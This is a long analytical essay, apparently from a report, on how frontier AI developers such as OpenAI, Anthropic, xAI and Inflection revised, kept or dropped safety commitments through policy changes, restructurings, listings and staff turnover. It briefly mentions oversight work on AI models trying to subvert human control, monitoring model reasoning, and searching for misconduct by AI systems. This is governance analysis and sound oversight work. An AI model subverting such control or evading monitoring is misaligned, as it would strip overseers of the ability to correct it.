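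Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats from advanced AI. It also reported a complaint that the revision had made mandatory testing for disinformation voluntary. One weakness of the clause is that it lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. Another is that outsiders can check only one of the four conditions, the public acknowledgement. OpenAI itself would judge whether the overall risk had risen, while it was losing business to a less careful competitor.

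### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its 2023 policy defined levels of danger and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind.

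Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) split the old policy into two parts. One contains the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever other companies do. The other contains more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Anthropic also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it described as public goals rather than hard commitments.

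The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Most likely, several companies will be close together and at least one will be careless or secretive, and then the policy doesn't require any delay. Anthropic clarified in April that it is free to pause anyway.

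OpenAI's clause leaves the usual requirements in place until a rival does something specific. Anthropic's new text has no binding pause by default, but evidence about competitors can bring the obligation back. This difference matters because good evidence about a competitor's safeguards is hard to get.

One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that it had found it difficult to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and shifted their focus towards competitiveness, and that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards needed for more dangerous models.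 It cited a report by the research organization RAND that described the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also gave competition as a reason. It argued that if careful companies paused and careless ones did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Firstpost quotes a statement to Business Insider in which the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

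Anthropic deserves some credit for revising its policy openly. It considered defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Loose definitions would have let it do less without changing the policy's wording, and hardly anyone outside the company would have noticed.

Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's change to the policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. A researcher who turned down other jobs because Anthropic had promised to pause, for example, can't get those years back. Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to be a living document. Both points are fair. The company had never promised to leave the policy unchanged, but a commitment to pause is only useful if it still holds when pausing is expensive.

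By July 2026 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had gone through nine versions in less than three years. In May 2025, the same month Anthropic first activated the stricter safeguards called ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Not every change loosened the policy, however. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal oversight body, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

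Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares the policy changes with the company's value. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it first promised to pause. By May 2026 it was worth $965 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). In the terms of the game, T had grown enormously. The rise in value doesn't prove that money caused the revision, but Anthropic named competition as a reason.

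### Anthropic reaches its own threshold

Less than nine months after revising its policy, Anthropic found that it had met the policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, allows two ways of meeting that threshold. The first is for models to become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best sustained pace it had seen without such help. The second also requires that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

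Doubling is a demanding standard here. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years in one would bring an 81-fold gain.

Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold on 10 November, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had shown. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the prospectus. In October Anthropic had warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened to it before. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so Anthropic told investors in a document that most people worried about AI safety would not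 normally read.

Acting on expectations is a sensible feature of the policy, because an acceleration shows up in benchmark scores only after the research behind it is finished. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that Anthropic's models crossed the threshold by mid-July. But outsiders cannot easily check an expectation. The prospectus does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

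The policy did not require Anthropic to stop training or releasing models at this threshold. It listed several things the company planned to do:

- Carry out ambitious research projects on security.
- Keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including misconduct by staff or by AI systems.
- Assess the behaviour of its models systematically.
- Get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them.
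- Report on all of this, with at least one external reviewer.

Anthropic had finished part of this list before the declaration. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), on 6 October, almost three months early, the company met its goal for finding ways around its own safeguards, though that goal covered only chemical and biological weapons.

The external review requirement has a gap. At least one outside reviewer must examine a risk report if the public version omits important information and the report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the threshold for automated research. But Anthropic's finding that it had met this threshold concerned future models and a general trend, and a day earlier it had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet it. Anthropic could therefore argue that none of its models triggers the review. There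 is no sign that it intends to do so, and METR reviewed its previous report even though no review was required.

In 2025, the earlier policy also treated a dramatic acceleration of AI progress as a threshold, but it was stricter as written because it committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. That threshold concerned what a model could do, so it is uncertain whether the November finding would have triggered it. Anthropic withdrew the commitment before it had to answer that question.

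Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason not to slow down. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the prospectus's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and notes the company's claim that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. Mowshowitz also took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would pace its development only if the rest of the industry did the same.

### What Anthropic did next

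Anthropic went further than its policy required. Amodei (2026) devotes a section of *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, to the company's voluntary actions. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. It wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

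Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a frontier-advancing model to help improve the next generation. During that time, it can still use the model for safety and security research if it judges this safe. It will delay pretraining again if the improvements are not good enough by January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

The threshold does not fully explain these steps. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that on 26 October, two weeks before declaring the threshold met, Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus a delay of more than a month. The same forecasts may have led to both decisions, but Anthropic attributed the delay to a higher safety standard it had set for itself.

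Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are ready. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. The criticism is mostly right, but the prospectus offers some reassurance because false statements to investors carry legal risk. For that reason, even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did move something. Securities law, which has nothing to do with AI safety, made a voluntary step more credible than the safety policy could.

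*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, probably under an international agreement. A company that slowed down alone for years would fall behind rivals that are only months away. The delay is therefore decent evidence that a developer will voluntarily accept some competitive disadvantage, but poor evidence that it would accept one large enough to lose its place.

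### Promises kept at a cost

Anthropic has kept some burdensome promises. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 even though it was not sure that its models had crossed the threshold that required them. It built classifiers to block dangerous requests and has kept improving them since. It later described the costs as reasonable, which suggests that the promise burdened the company without endangering it.

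A smaller case followed in February 2026. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report on every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross the relevant threshold in its policy, but it published the report anyway. This took some staff time and gave critics something new to criticize.

According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If that estimate is right, the sacrifice was large by the standards of this industry. But Anthropic does not seem to have promised the delay in advance, and the February policy would not clearly have required it. The same is true of the six-week delay. So the promises Anthropic kept about development and release required only manageable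 sacrifices, and its largest sacrifice was voluntary.

The dispute with the Pentagon is the main exception, because Anthropic gave up its military work to keep two of its limits on the use of Claude. Even there, the refusal may have won it some customers. When customers reward a company for keeping its promises, the company has less to gain by breaking them. But customers can only reward promises they know about, and few will hear that a developer has cut its testing from two months to two days.

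## Restructuring and who remains bound

Sometimes a promise lapses because the company that made it has changed. The company's owners may convert it to another legal form, sell it or list its shares, or a rival may hire most of its staff. Anyone who relied on the promise then has to work out who, if anyone, is still bound by it.

### What survives each kind of change

Company law protects customers and creditors fairly well. If a hospital has a five-year contract with an AI developer, the developer can't escape it by changing its legal form, and a company that absorbs the developer normally takes over the contract. Duties in a company's charter, the document that sets out its purpose and its shareholders' rights, last until someone with enough votes amends the charter. A public pledge isn't legally binding, so it continues only if the successor chooses to keep it.

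| Change | Contracts | Charter duties | Public pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion to another legal form | Stay in force | Depend on the new charter | Company can keep or drop them |
| Merger or takeover | Pass to the surviving company or stay with the subsidiary | Buyer can usually replace them | Buyer never made them |
| Hiring away of staff | Stay with the old company | Stay with the old company | Stay with the old company |
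| Stock market listing | Stay in force | Owners often rewrite the charter first | Company can keep or drop them, but must not mislead investors |

Many contracts let one side leave when the other gets a new owner. Even if an access agreement survives the change, it may be worth little. If it covers only the models a developer chooses to hand over, the new owner can hand over none. The White House pledges of 2023 and the Seoul commitments have no provision for successors.

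### OpenAI becomes a public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money. The subsidiary capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI warned investors that its duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit.

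In 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review that October and coordinated it with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. After both pressed OpenAI, it agreed in 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. Jennings announced on 28 October that she would not object to the revised plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

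Jennings and Bonta had this influence because OpenAI was a charity. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity.

### What the attorneys general can enforce

OpenAI gave overlapping undertakings to the two states. The memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) contains the following ones, among others:

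- On safety and security, the new corporation's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the corporation, but can attend its board meetings and gets the information its directors get.
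- The nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for itself or a move out of the state.

These undertakings are much stronger than a pledge. A court in San Francisco resolves disputes about them, and neither party can end the memorandum without the other's written consent. The committee had its powers before the restructuring, but under a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024 and could have repealed. OpenAI now has an obligation to the state of California to keep those powers in place. Bonta's office also gets regular meetings with OpenAI's directors and senior staff, and can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the transactions that require notice.

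However, only the attorney general can enforce the memorandum. An OpenAI employee who saw the company ignore the committee could report it to Bonta's office but could not sue under the memorandum. The undertakings also leave OpenAI a lot of discretion. The committee may halt a release but is never required to, and OpenAI still writes the risk thresholds. No undertaking requires a particular test or an outside evaluator. The attorney general could use the 21-day notice period to prepare a lawsuit but has no veto. The nonprofit keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, and its own board decides whether to give those up.

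The conversion also removed two older protections. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on their returns, which gives them more to gain from a fast launch. The mission used to take precedence in every decision, but now does so only in decisions about safety and security. On other matters, the directors balance it against profit. It will often be hard to tell which rule applies. For example, a launch date is both a safety question and a commercial one if the safety staff want two more months of testing and the sales staff have promised customers a launch in June.

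OpenAI's safety framework lets it adjust its requirements when a rival releases a risky model. The new rule could restrain its use of that clause, since it bars directors from loosening a safeguard to stop shareholders losing money to that rival. But directors could argue that OpenAI must stay at the frontier to fulfil its mission, and an attorney general would struggle to disprove that.

Critics of the conversion disagree about how much the attorneys general achieved. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It still thought the outcome was contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but substantially better than the first proposal. Another critic, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values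 on the business. That is a little too strong, since the nonprofit's board did dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, although he returned within days.

The nonprofit's independence is still in doubt because most of its directors could also sit on the corporation's board. The undertakings required only two directors who were not on that board, including the committee's chair, and gave OpenAI a year to comply. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put the nonprofit's stake in the business at about 26%, worth $130 billion. The stake is a large endowment for a charity, but it also gives the nonprofit a reason to want the business to grow.

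The undertakings did not settle private lawsuits. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, was already suing over its turn towards profit, and the memorandum reserved everyone's rights in other litigation. Musk's lawyer said the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" and promised to keep fighting, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Musk could cite his donations to the nonprofit, but most people have no such connection to OpenAI and depend on the two attorneys general.

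The states could also agree to loosen the terms. A critic told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to list its shares at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

### Inflection AI's promises and Microsoft's new staff

Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi, signed the White House pledges in July 2023. In March 2024 two of its three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, left for Microsoft with most of its roughly 70 employees. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models, but did not buy the company. Inflection carried on under a new chief executive and turned to selling AI systems to businesses.

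The promises still formally applied to Inflection, and it signed the Seoul commitments that May, two months after losing most of its staff. But the main 2023 promises concerned models more powerful than any then on the market, and a company that has stopped trying to build such models has little opportunity to keep or break those promises.

Inflection made its promises as a company, so they did not pass to Microsoft when it hired Inflection's staff. The public lost little by the move, though, because Microsoft had signed the same pledges on the same day as Inflection.

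That was luck, because if the team had gone to xAI, which had not signed the 2023 pledges, they could have built the model they had planned at Inflection with no public pledge covering it. The public would also have lost any commitment specific to Inflection, such as a safety policy stricter than that of the team's new employer. A company's pledge is therefore weak protection in an industry where a few dozen people can take most of the relevant ability with them when they leave.

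### xAI's changes of form and owner

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada public benefit corporation, which committed it to having a positive effect on society and reporting on its progress. xAI dropped that status in May 2024, while Musk was in court with OpenAI, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. The change drew so little notice that a year later xAI's lawyers still called it a benefit corporation in a lawsuit.

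xAI gave up its benefit corporation status, and with it a legal duty to the public, on 9 May. It signed the voluntary Seoul commitments 12 days later. The legal duty was probably weak, because benefit corporation laws mostly leave enforcement to shareholders and Musk controlled the company, but it had at least required reports.

xAI later merged with Musk's social network, X, in 2025 and did not restore its benefit status. On 2 February 2026, Musk announced that the rocket company SpaceX had acquired xAI (Berg, 2026, *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*). Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reports that xAI's parent had billions of dollars of debt at the time and faced growing regulatory scrutiny because its chatbot had spread sexualized images. In May, Musk confirmed that xAI would no longer be a separate company and that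 its products would carry the name SpaceXAI, according to *Following the merger* on the website it-daily.

That same month, CAISI announced its testing agreement with xAI. If the agreement is a contract, it should pass to whichever company absorbs xAI. xAI's Seoul commitments are less secure, because SpaceX did not sign them. Many people would expect SpaceX to treat itself as a signatory, but no rule requires it to.

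A government worried about such gaps can ask the new owner to sign again. The White House did something close to this in September 2026, when a senior figure from xAI joined its accord seven months after the takeover. The accord is still voluntary, but nobody can argue that the signatory belonged to a different company when they signed.

### Anthropic's listing and its benefit trust

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 without changing its legal form. It was already a public benefit corporation, so its contracts and policies remained in place. The listing brought in new owners, but Anthropic divided the votes so that these owners could not take control.

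It also had to describe that arrangement publicly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic designed to help keep itself to its mission, had drawn suspicion for years because its terms were secret. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, the trust elects and removes a majority of the board, and its members are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so public investors cannot outvote them.

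The trust's majority on Anthropic's board depends on a director it cannot appoint alone. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that the trust directly elects three of the seven directors, and the other shareholders, led by the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. Anthropic has put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on this committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

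If the trustees wanted to stop the release of a model and the chief executive refused, they could not dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would need four directors, and they can freely choose only three. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. The arrangement therefore protects Anthropic's mission from outside investors much better than from its founders. This may be fine while the founders care about safety as much as they say, but outsiders have to trust that they do.

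Anthropic's directors also have a looser duty than OpenAI's in one respect. They must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. They must do this even on safety questions, where OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' returns. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general had a similar chance to demand a stricter rule. A paper that Fortune described in June 2026 still judged Anthropic's structure the better of the two, though it found that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

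Anthropic warned investors that safety might cost them money. Its prospectus said its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The shares still closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Investors either accept that risk or doubt that Anthropic will put safety ahead of profit.

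The public benefit purpose doesn't commit Anthropic to any particular safety policy. In an amended filing, Anthropic told investors it was considering another update to its Responsible Scaling Policy to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. This update might make the policy stricter, but Anthropic could also loosen the policy without changing its charter if the board could defend the decision as responsible.

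Anthropic's commercial promises are much firmer, because cloud providers can sue if it doesn't pay. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Those payments would still be due during any pause in releases. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target, and people who own no shares have at least as much reason to ask.

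### When restructuring strengthens a duty

Restructuring can also give regulators an unusual chance to impose duties. Ordinarily, an attorney general who wanted OpenAI's safety committee to keep its power over releases would have had to sue and prove that the nonprofit was neglecting its mission. In 2025 OpenAI wanted approval for a transaction, so the attorneys general could bargain. In a letter to Bonta that May, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged arguments over the scope of his authority and whether California or Delaware law applied. The memorandum avoids at least part of that dispute because OpenAI accepted a California court's jurisdiction.

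This is the best case for treating restructuring as an opportunity, and the gains were substantial. But people tend to judge such a bargain against the company's opening offer, in this case the 2024 proposal. The nonprofit did very well by that measure, but compared with the 2019 structure, it gained enforceable safety powers and lost the caps on profit and the general priority of its mission.

The opportunity also depends on which regulator has a say. Neither xAI nor Inflection was a charity, so charity regulators had no role. Britain's competition authority examined Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff, found that it counted as a merger, and cleared it in September 2024. But its job was to protect competition, which didn't include asking who would test Inflection's next model.

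A stock market listing brings in a different regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Before a company can sell shares, the commission's staff may ask it to support its claims or say more about its risks, as The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains. Investors can then sue over a material false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

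However, securities law prohibits false statements to investors and doesn't stop a developer from changing its policies. Anthropic has told investors that it may revise its safety policy, so they could hardly claim that a revision deceived them. Investors can also recover damages only if they lost money. If a developer secretly weakened its testing and its shares rose for years, most of its shareholders would have few losses to recover, and people harmed by its model would have no claim under securities law.

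A stock market listing makes one public duty easier to enforce. Under Delaware law, shareholders who want to sue a benefit corporation for neglecting its balancing duty must normally own at least 2% of its shares, but in a listed company $2 million worth is enough if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price, 2% would have cost about $22 billion, while $2 million bought roughly 24,000 shares. A charity concerned with AI safety could afford the smaller stake. It would still struggle to win, because the law protects directors whose decision was informed and disinterested unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it.

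## Changes of leadership and staff

A developer can keep the same legal form, owners and safety policy, and still cooperate less because a few people have left. Suppose an access agreement promises an evaluator "relevant" training records. The researcher who negotiated it knows that both sides meant to include failed training runs. She answers the evaluator's emails and argues with the legal department when it wants to send less. Her successor has only the text to go on, is busy, and has no particular reason to argue. The evaluator gets fewer records, but nobody has clearly broken the agreement, and probably nobody outside notices.

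The best documented cases come from OpenAI, partly because so many people have left it and talked.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had unusually strong formal power over a frontier developer. It controlled the whole company, could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors, and owed its duty to humanity. On 17 November four of its six directors dismissed Altman, saying without giving examples that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

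The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman lasted five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no seat on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Altman returned on 22 November, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

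The threat worked because the staff would have gone to Microsoft and built similar models there, under directors with no duty to humanity. OpenAI's directors had such a duty and might have accepted the ruin of a valuable company to fulfil it, but the staff's move would have left them overseeing very little.

The role of safety in the crisis is less clear. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the crisis for OpenAI. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the findings, the previous directors had acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required removal, and the decision had not come from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. In May 2024, Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. If she is right, the directors had trouble overseeing safety well before they dismissed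 him.

The directors also contributed to their own defeat. They had no permanent successor ready, and they never gave the staff a specific reason for the dismissal to weigh against their loyalty to Altman. A better prepared board might have won. But the power to dismiss a chief executive is little use if the staff will follow him out, and directors can't be sure whether the staff will do that until they try to dismiss him.

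Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who did not sign the staff letter, wanted the crisis to end with stronger oversight. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he agreed that the board should have resigned but objected that the letter did not call for an independent replacement.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. A new Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike would do the work over four years. Every team at a frontier developer wants more computing power, so keeping this promise meant giving up far more than a pledge to publish a report would.

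The wording of the promise was ambiguous. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power a year by July 2023. It could read the promise as 20 units in total, or five a year for four years. If the company's capacity then doubled every year, five units would be 5% of the total in the first year and about 0.6% in the fourth. A researcher who expected a fifth of the company's total capacity would expect 160 units in that fourth year. Sutskever and Leike were in the best position to insist on a generous reading.

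Fortune reported that the team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team that month, ten months into the four years. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI has not published figures that would show how large the shortfall was or how it interpreted the promise.

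The shortage came before the leaders left, so turnover did not start this failure. The broken promise may have helped drive them out. Once they had left and the team no longer existed, nobody was specifically responsible for requesting the rest of what had been promised.

### Who was in charge of catastrophic risk

OpenAI's Preparedness team, created in 2023, tracks whether models could cause a catastrophe. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning and did not announce the change. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, held the post for about eight months, then became what he called "an intern" on a healthcare team. The public learned of his move about three weeks later from his LinkedIn page.

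A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had moved safety governance to a Safety Advisory Group of staff, whose leadership would rotate every year. This is a reasonable design, and in principle it depends less on one person than a team with a single head does. But OpenAI did not name the group's members in the safety framework it published that week, so outsiders could not tell who was responsible. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a single head again.

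Turnover was also high on the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI created in May 2024 to advise the board. Of the five senior employees who joined it alongside the directors, only two still had the same or similar roles at the company by April 2025. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that they "could never really tell what we had promised", or who was working on it.

Staff changes matter because someone has to interpret a safety promise each time it applies, although these departures do not prove that testing got worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Earlier that year it had released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the safety report, in which it called the tool a frontier model. Commercial pressure could explain both decisions, but an established safety lead is more likely than a newcomer to win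 an argument about whether a model counts as frontier.

### The three dismissals of 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation and was working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. Jasmine Wang had coined the term "pacing" for a deliberate slowdown of AI development, according to a letter the three published on 8 October.

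Each gave a different account of their dismissal. Korbak, whose job was to talk to METR, was told he was dismissed for how he communicated with it, but got no details and nothing in writing, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Balesni was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Wang's dismissal concerned access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* adds that she had told the executive after opening a sensitive message by accident. In their letter, the three said they had coordinated with board members and senior executives about their outside contacts.

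OpenAI responded that the three people it had dismissed had broken clear policies on sensitive information. According to the Associated Press (2026), it called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about "speaking out". It told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond work with an outside evaluator. A research leader also told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping its promise to let in outside assessors.

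OpenAI has not publicly explained what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, who received it or which rule they broke, and the researchers have not produced evidence that their safety work was the real reason for their dismissal. OpenAI might have had good grounds for one dismissal and poor grounds for another, since reading an executive's email is very different from talking to METR. METR could perhaps clear up part of this, but it declined to comment.

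Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI may have legal or ethical reasons for keeping quiet, but thinks its record justifies suspicion. Aschenbrenner, for example, says OpenAI dismissed him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. The company also has a real interest in controlling information. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, AI companies worry that on-site evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals.

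The dismissals could weaken cooperation whichever account is true. Another OpenAI employee who works with METR cannot learn from the public statements what Korbak should have done differently, so the safest choice for that employee is to tell evaluators less than the agreement allows. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations. A written rule would also help the company if it really is worried about leaks.

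### Whether the promised assessors arrived

On 12 September, before the dismissals, Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The researchers feared that the company would use their departure as an excuse to withdraw, but it did not. METR and Redwood published a summary of their tests of OpenAI's monitoring system on 22 October, three weeks after the news about their former contact. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations whose staff would work as embedded assessors.

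| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with a list of approved employees |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in one large training run | Narrower than the survey METR proposed |
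| Transluce | Check the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |

OpenAI promised the assessors source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models where their work requires these, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But they lack some of the access that employees have. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with bad news about a manager would probably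 not contact Apollo.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz points out that none of the four outside assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI replies that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. So far, OpenAI has brought in outsiders as promised but has not given them the access it promised.

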